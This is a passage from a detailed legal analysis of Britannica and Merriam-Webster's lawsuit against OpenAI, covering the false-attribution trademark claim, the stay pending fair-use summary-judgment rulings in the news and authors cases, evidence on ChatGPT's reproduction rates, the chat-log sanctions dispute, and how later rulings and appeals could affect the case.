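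ChatGPT also warns users that it can make mistakes. OpenAI could argue that nobody who has read the warning would treat an answer as Britannica's own work. But a general warning doesn't tell readers that a particular attribution is false, and a specific citation may outweigh the warning. The Second Circuit held in *Home Box Office v. Showtime* (1987) that a company relying on disclaimers to cure confusion must produce evidence that they work. OpenAI can't easily do that on a motion to dismiss. Reed Smith advises AI developers to consider a notice that distinguishes AI-generated summaries from content a publisher has endorsed.

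Cohere also argued more broadly that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as a model's answers. It relied on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), in which the Supreme Court limited when plaintiffs can use the Lanham Act to claim credit for creative work. McMahon read that decision as covering only defendants who present someone else's content as their own. Britannica instead alleges that OpenAI presents its own product's text as Britannica's.

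### The weaker complaint about missing text

The complaint about omissions is harder to fit into this framework, because the text does come from Britannica. The publishers can cite *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), in which the Second Circuit sided with the comedy group Monty Python after ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme and broadcast the rest under the group's name. The court thought a badly cut version could misrepresent the group's work. OpenAI would probably question how much of that reasoning still holds after *Dastar*.

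The examples in the Perplexity complaint are not very persuasive. A user asked for "the exact passages" from Britannica's article on druids, and Perplexity returned some paragraphs word for word and left out others. In a second exchange, the user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics and then for exact passages. Perplexity reproduced the sections on quantum mechanics and fundamental forces but skipped the ones between them, on relativistic mechanics and on conservation laws and symmetry. "Exact passages" doesn't necessarily mean the whole article, and someone interested in quantum physics might not mind the omission of relativistic mechanics.

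This theory is also in tension with the copyright counts. OpenAI could fix an omission by reproducing the missing paragraphs, but that would make the alleged copying worse. It could also label the text as an excerpt. Stein might let the theory proceed along with the stronger one about invented text, but if OpenAI challenged it separately, it would be the part of the false-designation claim most likely to fail.

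### The suit against Perplexity

The publishers' earlier lawsuit, filed against Perplexity on 10 September 2025, has produced no known ruling on this theory. The complaint has three counts: copying for retrieval, infringing outputs, and the Lanham Act claim. It also quotes a report that praised OpenAI as a company whose web crawlers follow best practices. OpenAI may quote that passage in its defense, but it has no bearing on what ChatGPT attributes to Britannica.

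On 3 November 2025 Perplexity moved to dismiss the output count, as Bloomberg Law and MLex's *Perplexity urges dismissal of Britannica, Webster's 'output' infringement claim* reported. It did not seek to dismiss the trademark count, so a decision on that motion would not test the trademark claim. As of June 2026, Law360 listed no later development in the case, which is before Judge Rochon.

Perplexity, by contrast, moved to dismiss similar trademark claims that the Times brought against it in December 2025. It renewed the motion on 17 April 2026, after the Times revised its complaint. The Times and the Chicago Tribune, which has a parallel copyright case, opposed the motion on 15 May, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Judge Loretta Preska is presiding over the case.

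Perplexity hasn't explained the difference. It filed its motion in Britannica's case ten days before McMahon ruled, so her decision can't have deterred it. It may have thought the Times's complaint was easier to attack, since Britannica had at least given examples of omissions. Fame may also have mattered. Against the Times, Perplexity disputed the fame of only WIRECUTTER and THE ATHLETIC, not that of the newspaper's name, which "Britannica" and "Merriam-Webster" resemble much more closely.

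### Waiting for rulings about copyright

Because of the stay, the trademark claim must wait for decisions that probably won't address trademarks. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the News cases addresses training, web browsing and the removal of copyright information, but has no section on trademarks. The Times and the Daily News papers had already given up their dilution claims, which Stein dismissed with prejudice in August, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported.

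Those dismissals don't prevent Britannica from pursuing its own claim, and Stein did not find that the newspapers' claims lacked merit. But the Daily News papers had already defeated a motion to dismiss and gone through discovery, so their decision to drop the claims is a little discouraging for Britannica. Perhaps they found few false attributions in ChatGPT's logs. It is equally possible that they wanted a simpler case for trial. False attributions also matter more to a publisher like Britannica, whose main selling point is accuracy.

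The copyright arguments could still affect the trademark count indirectly. OpenAI says in its motion that its models answer questions "in the model's own words", which helps it against a claim of copying but would be awkward if ChatGPT had attributed those words to Britannica. If OpenAI shows that its models rarely reproduce articles, however, it will also weaken the allegation about incomplete reproductions.

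Waiting can weaken a trademark owner's case for a preliminary injunction. Under the Lanham Act, a plaintiff who shows that it is likely to win gets a presumption of irreparable harm, but OpenAI could try to rebut that presumption by pointing to the publishers' agreement to a long stay. If the publishers eventually win on dilution, they will need to prove that OpenAI acted wilfully to recover money as well as an injunction, which is probably why they allege that it knew about the false attributions.

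The stay, which both sides agreed to, gives other judges time to develop the law. Preska could decide whether a complaint needs specific examples of invented text before Stein has to consider the question, and evidence in the Cohere case could show whether readers believe these attributions.

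## The fair-use defence as argued in the older cases

Because of the stay, OpenAI has not had to plead fair use against Britannica. It is arguing that defence for training and retrieval in the News cases, and for training on books in the Class cases. Stein now has the evidence and most of the briefs in both sets of cases.

### The motions and their timetable

All sides moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. OpenAI filed one brief about books and a shorter one about news, which relies on the books brief for the general law of fair use. Microsoft filed its own motion. The news publishers asked Stein to reject the fair-use defence and hold both companies liable for collecting their articles, training on them and trading copies of them. According to the Authors Guild, the authors want a similar ruling about pirated books.

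When both sides move for summary judgment, the judge can grant either motion or deny both. Fair use is a legal question for the judge, although a jury may have to settle disputed facts first.

The parties originally planned to finish their briefs by 16 October, then asked to extend the deadline to 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026). They filed their oppositions on 23 October and their replies in November. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced on 24 November that briefing in the authors' case was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing. No date for oral argument is public yet.

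The News cases will take longer. In September the news publishers sought judgment on their retrieval and output claims against Microsoft only. They said the same claims against OpenAI were not ready for judgment until the court resolved their motion for sanctions over ChatGPT's conversation logs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that in November Stein told them to file any motion for judgment against OpenAI by 25 November, with OpenAI's opposition due on 11 December and a reply on 18 December. It is unclear whether they filed. Stein has to consider retrieval anyway, because OpenAI's own motion asks him to find that it is fair use.

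### Rulings from other courts

Both sides rely on two decisions from the federal court in Northern California in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that Anthropic's use of pirated copies from LibGen and similar sites was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found that training on books was fair use, but on narrower grounds. According to the Copyright Society (2025), Meta won because the authors had too little evidence of "market dilution", the theory that AI-generated works could flood a market and crowd out human authors. Chhabria indicated that plaintiffs with better evidence would probably win.

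Neither decision binds Stein or deals with retrieval. The plaintiffs in those cases also did not show that the models had produced infringing copies of their works, as Lee (2025), a law professor who runs Chat GPT Is Eating the World, told a Senate committee. He agreed with both outcomes but said that even training a model might not be fair use if the model routinely reproduced its training text. The news publishers are trying to prove that ChatGPT does this.

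*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is less helpful to OpenAI. Ross copied headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the Westlaw database, to train a competing legal search tool. A trial judge rejected its fair-use defence in February 2025, and Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI distinguishes its own training from the Third Circuit's ruling. A defendant has little reason to distinguish a ruling that favours it, so the appeals court probably sided with Thomson Reuters at least in part. The obvious difference is that Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw and found existing court opinions without writing new text, though headnotes are more like encyclopedia entries than novels are.

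Another decision may come from *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, also in Northern California. Judge Charles Breyer was due to hear a summary judgment motion in that case on 30 October, according to a filing by the Association of American Publishers (2026), which opposed the motion with two other publishing groups.

Stein must follow the Second Circuit, and OpenAI relies heavily on that court's 2015 decision in *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google had scanned whole library books so that people could search them and see short snippets around their search terms. The Second Circuit approved the search function, the snippets and the digital copies Google gave the libraries, but it analysed each use separately. Stein may therefore reach different conclusions about training and retrieval.

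### The purpose of training

Under the first factor, OpenAI compares the purpose of the articles with its own use of them. Journalists wrote them for people to read, while OpenAI says it used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world so that its models could write new text. It says it collected as broad a range of text as possible, without targeting news, mainly from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of billions of web pages. It also points out that the plaintiffs use its models themselves, including through ChatExplorer, a tool at the Times.

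The news publishers define the purpose more broadly, arguing that both training and retrieval serve the original purpose of delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait based on a photograph of the musician Prince. The Supreme Court held that when a copy serves much the same purpose as the original, a commercial user needs a particular justification for copying. The publishers say OpenAI had none, since the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise to material outside their training data.

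That admission could matter a lot if Stein requires a justification for copying these particular articles. OpenAI can answer that almost any single source is dispensable in a collection of billions of pages, so the publishers' test would rule out training on nearly everything. OpenAI also accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing, which lets ChatGPT discuss current events. The criticism is fair, because training can't give a model information about events that happen after it ends. OpenAI probably has the better argument on the purpose of training, especially since both California judges found training highly transformative.

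How OpenAI obtained the articles may weaken its position. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reported that OpenAI acquired the New York Times Annotated Corpus, with more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, under a licence limited to non-commercial research, education and technology development. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026) describes further allegations:

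- From 2019 to 2022 Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine, under the code name Project Taxi.
- Microsoft then built and ran a secret crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango.
- An OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall".

OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls. It says it took Common Crawl data that was subject to Common Crawl's own robots.txt policy and used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites. It also says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further after the main run) on the Annotated Corpus, which leaves open whether it used the corpus in some other way.

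*Bartz* suggests that Stein could treat unlawful collection as an infringement in its own right, even if training is fair. Sag opposes this in his brief, arguing that the source of the text matters only to the market factor. The question is more pressing in the authors' case, where the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of downloading pirated books.

### What OpenAI copied, and how much

OpenAI relies on the second factor, the nature of the work, because news articles are published and highly factual. Its examples include sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snowfall totals. These examples are not typical of the journalism in the case. The factor still tends to favour OpenAI, but it seldom decides a fair-use dispute.

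On the third factor, the amount used, the news publishers stress that OpenAI copied entire articles. OpenAI does not dispute that it may have done so, but argues that the amount was reasonable for training and that, under the *Google* decision, the relevant amount is how much the public gets to see.

The number of articles taken is in dispute. The publishers have asserted, or put in issue, 10.8 million works, though PPC Land's report describes that figure as their count of articles taken. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts find only 6.3 million of those works in the training data, which leaves about 4.5 million with no evidence of copying. The Times accounts for 6,030,928 of the asserted articles, published between 1928 and 2024.

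The news publishers are seeking summary judgment only on articles that meet strict tests, to avoid arguments over borderline matches. For the Times and the Daily News papers, the text in the defendants' data must contain at least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences and share a run of 16 words with it. The publishers' experts first remove quotations, punctuation and numbers, so that two reports do not match merely because they quote the same speech.

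Ziff Davis counts a match if at least 95 percent of an article's words appear in the other text. It also accepts 80 percent if the words the two texts share make up a large enough fraction of all the distinct words in either. Anything below these thresholds would go to a jury. A plaintiff with OpenAI's datasets could apply the same tests to other articles, but OpenAI also disputes who owns millions of the works and whether the owners registered them.

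### How often ChatGPT reproduces articles

The evidence on how often ChatGPT reproduces articles affects three of the fair-use factors. If ChatGPT rarely repeats them, training is easier to see as having a new purpose, the public sees little of what OpenAI copied, and the answers are less likely to replace the originals. OpenAI's brief reports the following tests, including those by the other side's experts.

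| Who ran the test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012% |
| News publishers' experts | Ran their own analyses of reproduction | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 random articles, producing over 68,000 answers | No reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert | Used over 9,400 "adversarial" prompts to try to extract 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
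| Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Used over 250 million prompts, some on non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of asserted works; under 4.4% of each of those works on average |

The 24 reproductions amount to about one in every 833,000 conversations, and the longest passages the parties identified were 29 and 43 words. Copying news articles is therefore a tiny part of what ChatGPT does. But the 20 million conversations cover all its uses, including writing code and planning meals, so the rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT copies an article when a user asks about the news.

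Even at this small rate, 10 billion ChatGPT conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions. The news publishers also complain about close paraphrases, which a search for verbatim text misses.

The last row shows what someone can extract with great effort. OpenAI points out that the experts used settings unavailable to people who just open ChatGPT. It compares their 4.4 percent with the 16 percent of a book that experts extracted in the *Google* case, where the Second Circuit still found fair use. The comparison helps OpenAI, but the 4.4 percent is an average, which can hide a few articles that the models reproduced at length. And if the 2.6 percent rate applies to nearly all of the 10.8 million, the experts may have extracted parts of as many as 280,000 articles.

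The low rates of reproduction are some of OpenAI's best evidence that training is fair use. The news publishers' experts found rates no higher than OpenAI's own, so the publishers offer a different explanation for those rates and also argue that training causes a different kind of harm.

### The sanctions motion over the chat logs

The news publishers say OpenAI manipulated the sample of 20 million conversations. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court to sanction OpenAI. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that a lawyer for the Daily News papers accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

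According to their brief, the News Plaintiffs (2026) first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected, partly because of the technical burden, and they accepted its offer of 20 million as an initial step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the full sample, and Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to do so. OpenAI asked Stein to overturn the order, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosing so much private information was wholly disproportionate to the needs of the case. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

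By then OpenAI had produced the sample, but had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in it, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

According to the sanctions motion, OpenAI had also deleted more than a million of the conversations originally selected for the sample, despite Wang's May 2025 order to preserve such data, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The news publishers say these changes affected 10 percent of the sample, although their two figures add up to closer to 9 percent. They also say the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT used retrieval.

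The publishers' most serious allegation concerns OpenAI's repeated statements to the court that it could not readily search its training data or logs for their articles. In April 2026 Vincent Monaco, an employee testifying on OpenAI's behalf, acknowledged in a second deposition that it could search logs. He also said that by June 2023 the company had assembled 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe.

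OpenAI has defended itself mainly on privacy grounds. Its website says the Times originally demanded 1.4 billion conversations and that the people in them have nothing to do with the lawsuit. In letters quoted in the motion, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample. They later said the plaintiffs had been able to inspect this dataset since April 2025.

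The news publishers want the court to:

- bar OpenAI from using the sample;
- find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles;
- forbid OpenAI to argue otherwise;
- tell the jury about these findings;
- make OpenAI pay their costs.

The first request is the most realistic. Federal rules let a court exclude evidence when a party disobeys a discovery order, and Wang has already criticised OpenAI's conduct in several rulings. The proposed finding of systematic copying is much more drastic. A court can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of it. OpenAI routinely deletes some chats, including those that users ask it to delete, so intent would be hard to prove.

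The replaced conversations alone probably don't explain the low count. Even if 10 percent of the original sample was missing and those conversations contained reproductions ten times as often as the rest, the total would be only about 50. The news publishers have a better argument about the billions of conversations that OpenAI deleted before anyone selected a sample, because nobody can now check what they contained.

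No ruling on the motion is known. If the court excluded the sample, OpenAI would lose its figure of 24, but the tests with specially written prompts would remain because they do not depend on the logs. The loss would matter more for retrieval because, according to the motion, the sample is the only source of conversations in which ChatGPT consulted web pages, apart from a smaller set produced in May 2026.

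### Harm to the market from training

On the fourth factor, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT has not hurt the news publishers and that any harm would be of a kind that doesn't count under copyright law. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, used data on individual users to test whether people visited the publishers' sites less after they started using ChatGPT, and found no effect. He had too little data to do this for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no effect.

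OpenAI also notes that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and that Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5 percent that year. This growth doesn't rule out harm, because the publishers might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Goldfarb's analysis addresses that possibility more directly. OpenAI says the news publishers' experts criticised it but produced no empirical analysis of their own.

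The news publishers reply that they don't need to prove harm, because OpenAI must prove fair use. Much of their evidence is redacted. In the public part, Microsoft's records show that users clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from Bing, though not by how much. The publishers also cite the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. That ratio shows that OpenAI sends publishers few readers, but not that its users would otherwise have visited their sites.

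The Copilot records and the Cloudflare figure are of little use in judging training, because crawling and click-through rates relate mostly to products that fetch or summarise current pages. The training articles are far older. More than 95 percent of the Times's asserted works appeared before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. OpenAI reasonably doubts that people who learn an old fact from ChatGPT would otherwise have bought a subscription to the Times.

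OpenAI argues that losing readers doesn't count against fair use if those readers were looking for facts. In the *Google* case, the Second Circuit said that a snippet might satisfy someone who needed only a historical fact, and that the author could not complain because copyright doesn't protect facts. This reasoning fits many ChatGPT answers, but Google showed a few lines and pointed readers to the book, whereas ChatGPT can write a complete article on the same subject.

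#### Market dilution and the withdrawn study

The news publishers argue that the market will suffer even if ChatGPT copies none of their sentences, because its users can generate competing articles cheaply. They calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent each. They cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

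The market dilution theory comes from *Kadrey*, where Chhabria suggested that news might be especially vulnerable to competition from AI-generated works. Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing works. The Second Circuit has not adopted the theory. To win on it, the publishers would need evidence beyond low prices that generated articles take readers or revenue from theirs, and that training on their articles contributed to that loss.

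The MDL plaintiffs lost one piece of evidence for the dilution theory before the oppositions were due. They had submitted a paper on dilution by the researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty and an expert report by Michael Lasinski that relied on it. On 23 September OpenAI asked Stein to strike the paper, saying that the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped to fund it without disclosing this. The plaintiffs did not oppose the motion, and on 6 October Stein struck both the paper and Lasinski's supplemental report. Because the motion was unopposed, his order is not evidence of whether the findings were sound. The loss still matters because the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence of dilution.

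The publishers also claim lost licence fees, because other AI companies already pay for news. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to treat lost payments for training as market harm, since an owner can always say it would have charged for the disputed use. Sag agrees and adds that licensing text at internet scale is impossible. But he concedes that *indirect expressive substitution* may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances, and that a lack of lawful access to the works may also matter. The news publishers could use the second concession if they prove that OpenAI bypassed their paywalls.

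### Retrieval

OpenAI calls its retrieval system Browse. ChatGPT sends a search query to Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then requests the contents of only the pages that look relevant.

OpenAI says all four factors favour this copying:

- **Purpose:** Browse is a research tool that extracts facts, whereas the articles are meant to engage readers.
- **Nature:** The articles are published and factual.
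- **Amount:** ChatGPT uses only relevant excerpts and limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer.
- **Market:** The *Google* decision rules out any claim for readers who only wanted facts.

To argue that the purpose of its copying was fair, OpenAI cites older cases in which courts allowed companies to copy a protected work internally to get at material that copyright does not protect. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for example, the games company Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

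OpenAI also argues that most of the alleged copying was very limited, because in more than 96 percent of the instances the publishers identified, it received only Bing's snippets and never requested the page itself. If Stein accepts this, much of the dispute will be about Microsoft, whose crawler built Bing's index.

The publishers' case is stronger when a model retrieves current articles than it is on training. A model answering a question about yesterday's election has just obtained yesterday's reporting. Its answer serves much the same purpose as the article, for the same reader on the same day, so the user may have no reason to open the article. Because the reporting is new, the age of the training articles doesn't help OpenAI here.

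The precedents are also less favourable to OpenAI. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), another judge in Manhattan rejected fair use for a service that collected online news and sent excerpts to paying subscribers. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes, which let clients search and watch recorded television news, because the service took licensing revenue that belonged to Fox News. OpenAI does not cite the TVEyes decision in its news brief. It could distinguish both cases because Meltwater and TVEyes gave customers the original words or pictures, whereas ChatGPT is supposed to write its own text. That argument depends on how often ChatGPT does so, which is why the dispute over the logs matters here.

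#### Whether publishers consented by not blocking OpenAI

OpenAI's fallback argument for retrieval is that the publishers' conduct gave it permission, known as an implied licence. In March 2023 it announced the name of the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users and explained how to block it with robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the crawler. The Intercept blocked it in January 2024. OpenAI says it was entitled to infer consent until each publisher blocked the crawler, just as courts have allowed search engines to copy pages whose owners did not opt out.

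The news publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. Consent is particularly hard to infer after the Times sued in December 2023, even though the newspaper had not yet blocked the crawler. The court in *Meltwater* also rejected an implied licence based on robots.txt. OpenAI says the judge wrongly assumed that the file could not distinguish between uses, and says its separately named crawlers let publishers choose which uses to allow.

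Even if this argument succeeds, it would protect OpenAI only for copies made before a publisher blocked the crawler. The argument also depends on what each publisher knew and did, so the result for the Times would not decide it for other publishers.

### The government and the friends of the court

The federal government sided with OpenAI on training three days before the motions. The Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September under a statute that lets the department address the government's interests in any federal lawsuit. The department argues that copying text to train a language model is highly transformative because its purpose is to build an interactive tool, not to entertain or educate readers with the copied text.

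The department's policy arguments concern national security and competition. It says that if developers had to buy licences, American companies would fall behind rivals in countries with weaker copyright enforcement, and only the largest technology companies might be able to pay. Most of the fees would go to established media companies with large archives. The department takes no position on whether licensing would be practical.

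It also rejects market dilution. As Sag noted in a favourable review of the statement, the department treats Chhabria's discussion of the theory as *dicta*, remarks unnecessary to his decision and made without full argument from the parties. But the US Copyright Office has endorsed the theory.

The news publishers asked Stein to give the statement "little weight", Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. Courts do not have to defer to the executive branch on what the Copyright Act means, so the statement can influence Stein only if it persuades him. It also helps OpenAI less on retrieval than on training, because the department addresses only the training stage and says each use needs its own analysis. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* also identifies the separation of training from outputs as a central point of the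 filing.

Outside groups submitted briefs in late October, and Stein accepted 56 of them on 6 November. In *Majority of … Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*, Harfield (2026) counted 52 at the start of November and found that most backed the plaintiffs. She wrote it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Hendrix lists the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, among the plaintiffs' supporters.

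On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings supporting its side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) identifies their sources, which include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations, Lee and Sag, and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. Stein won't base his decision on the number of briefs, and many of them repeat the parties' own arguments.

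The brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, may be harder to dismiss because it supports neither side. In it, the foundation told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. OpenAI left this brief out of its selection.

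## What happens to the case once the motions are decided

Stein's rulings on these motions will end the pause in Britannica's suit, but they won't decide the case. The publishers and OpenAI will have to tell him what should happen next, and they will probably disagree.

### The status report and the dates after it

The parties have 30 days from the rulings to file a joint status report, according to the stipulation as reprinted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World. If Stein decided every pending motion on 1 March 2027, the report would be due on 31 March.

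The stipulation sets no new date for OpenAI to answer the complaint or move to dismiss it. Since the stay lasts only until Stein resolves the motions, OpenAI's old response period could arguably start running again on 1 March, a month before the report is due. OpenAI's lawyers would want a new date in writing, and the publishers would have little reason to refuse. If OpenAI then moved to dismiss at the end of April, a ruling might not come until mid-2028, because Stein took more than 13 months to decide OpenAI's February 2024 motion against the Times. The publishers could ask to start discovery in the meantime, since a motion to dismiss doesn't automatically halt it.

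The dates are less clear if Stein rules in stages. Suppose he decides the News cases on 1 March and the Class cases on 1 June. The report would be due on 31 March if the earlier ruling starts the 30 days, and on 1 July if the later one does. July fits the terms of the stay better, but the clause on the report refers to "rulings on such motion(s)" and to "the MDL decision", in the singular, so a party that wants the case to resume sooner could argue for March.

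Retrieval could add another date, because the news publishers' motion against OpenAI on that issue, if they filed one, is on a later schedule and may have to wait for a ruling on sanctions. The cautious course would be to file a short report by the earliest possible deadline and ask Stein whether the stay continues. He would probably keep it in place until he had dealt with both training and retrieval, because Britannica's first count combines them.

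A denial would also start the 30 days, because it resolves a motion even though it sends the dispute to trial. Britannica could therefore be back in court before a jury hears the Times's case.

### Who the rulings bind

A loss for the Times would not bind Britannica, which is not a party to that case. The leading authority is *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008). Greg Herrick had sued the Federal Aviation Administration for technical documents about a vintage aeroplane and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then sued for the same documents, using the same lawyer. The lower courts threw out Taylor's suit, holding that Herrick had been his "virtual representative". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that theory, because people are generally entitled to their own day in court even if someone else has already lost on the same point.

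The Court listed six exceptions, including one for people who agreed to accept the earlier result and one for people who controlled the earlier lawsuit. Neither fits Britannica, which agreed to wait for the rulings but did not agree in the stipulation to accept them. The exception for class actions could matter more. If Stein certified a class of book owners broad enough to include the publisher of a printed dictionary, Merriam-Webster would have to opt out to avoid being bound by the judgment on those books.

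OpenAI has less protection because it is a party to the older cases. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission had already proved at trial that a company had issued a misleading statement to its shareholders. The Supreme Court allowed shareholders in a separate suit to rely on that finding without proving it again. Britannica could try to do the same with an issue that OpenAI lost, if:

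- the issue is identical in both cases;
- OpenAI had a full and fair opportunity to contest it, and did so;
- the court decided it and needed to do so to reach its judgment.

Even then, a judge can refuse if the result would be unfair. In *Parklane* the Court was particularly wary of plaintiffs who could easily have joined the earlier case but chose to wait for its outcome. OpenAI could argue that Britannica did the same. The publishers would reply that they did sue, that Stein raised the idea of waiting, and that OpenAI agreed to it.

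The requirement that the issues be identical would probably limit Britannica more. Fair use depends on particular works and markets, so a finding that ChatGPT harmed the market for news would not establish harm to encyclopedias. Britannica could more easily rely on findings about OpenAI's own conduct, such as how it collected web pages or what its systems copy when ChatGPT opens a page.

Timing could also be a problem, because a ruling that OpenAI is liable is not a final judgment while damages are undecided. The Second Circuit has sometimes treated firm rulings as binding before they were final. But if OpenAI settled with the Times first, Britannica might have no binding ruling to rely on.

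Britannica's other lawsuits could hurt it in the same way, because it is a party to them. In its complaint against Perplexity, Britannica (2025) objects to answers that paraphrase or summarise its articles. If the company lost on that point in a final judgment, OpenAI could argue that the ruling also binds Britannica on comparable summaries.

Stein's reasoning is likely to matter more than any of these rules. He is unlikely to find that training on news was fair use and then take a different view of the same training runs a year later. But judges sometimes change their minds, as Judge Stephanos Bibas did in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the case about copied legal headnotes. In September 2023 he decided that a jury should resolve fair use. Two days before the trial he postponed it, and in February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly every issue, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised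 to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Britannica would have a better chance of changing Stein's mind with new evidence about reference works than by repeating the Times's arguments.

### How an appeal could lengthen the wait

A party can normally appeal only once its case is over, and summary judgment may not finish the News cases. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) concedes in a footnote that a claim about any particular answer "would require a separate analysis of copyright infringement". The news publishers could therefore still have claims about particular answers even if OpenAI won that motion in full.

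Stein could still allow an earlier appeal. Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge enter final judgment on some of the claims in a case after finding "no just reason for delay". 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b) lets a judge certify a non-final order for appeal if it involves a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement, and if an immediate appeal could end the litigation sooner. The party that wants to appeal then has ten days to ask the appeals court, which can refuse.

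Whether training is fair use looks like an obvious question to certify. It would be less suitable if Stein's answer relied heavily on disputed evidence, because § 1292(b) is meant for questions of law. If he ordered OpenAI to stop using certain data or models, OpenAI could appeal the injunction immediately without his permission.

The *Ross* case reached the Third Circuit under § 1292(b). Bibas issued his second ruling on 11 February 2025, as the ABA Journal reported, and later certified two questions at the parties' request: whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross had made fair use of them. Writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) decided both in Thomson Reuters' favour on 29 September 2026, more than 19 months after the ruling. At that pace, an appeal from a ruling on 1 March 2027 would end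 in October 2028, and the losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

A party that wanted to pause Britannica's case until an appeal was decided would have to ask Stein. OpenAI would have good reason to ask if it had lost. The publishers could object that *Landis* discourages making an unwilling party wait that long. If the Times had lost, the publishers might want to wait, because a reversal would revive their training claim at almost no cost to them.

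### Four possible outcomes

No ruling in the older cases would automatically remove any of Britannica's five counts. OpenAI would have to file a motion, and the publishers could answer it with their own evidence. The table shows which parts of the copyright case would probably survive.

| Outcome in the older cases | Count 1, training | Count 1, retrieval | Count 2, outputs, and count 3, vicarious infringement |
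|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wins on training | Probably fails | Survives unless OpenAI also wins on retrieval | Survive, mainly for close copies |
| The publishers win on both | Survives | Survives | Survive |
| Training is fair use, retrieval is not | Probably fails | Survives | Survive |
| Stein denies the motions | Survives | Survives | Survive |

The other two counts depend little on how the motions are decided. Count 4, contributory infringement, is likely to fail because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*. Count 5, the Lanham Act claim, should survive because the motions don't concern trademarks.

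**If OpenAI wins on training,** it would probably ask for early summary judgment on the training claim, with discovery limited to whatever is different about reference works. Losing that claim would be serious for Britannica, since it covers nearly 100,000 articles, while the output claim covers only what ChatGPT has reproduced. The publishers might ask Stein to pause the training claim until the Second Circuit rules, and to let them start discovery on outputs and false attributions.

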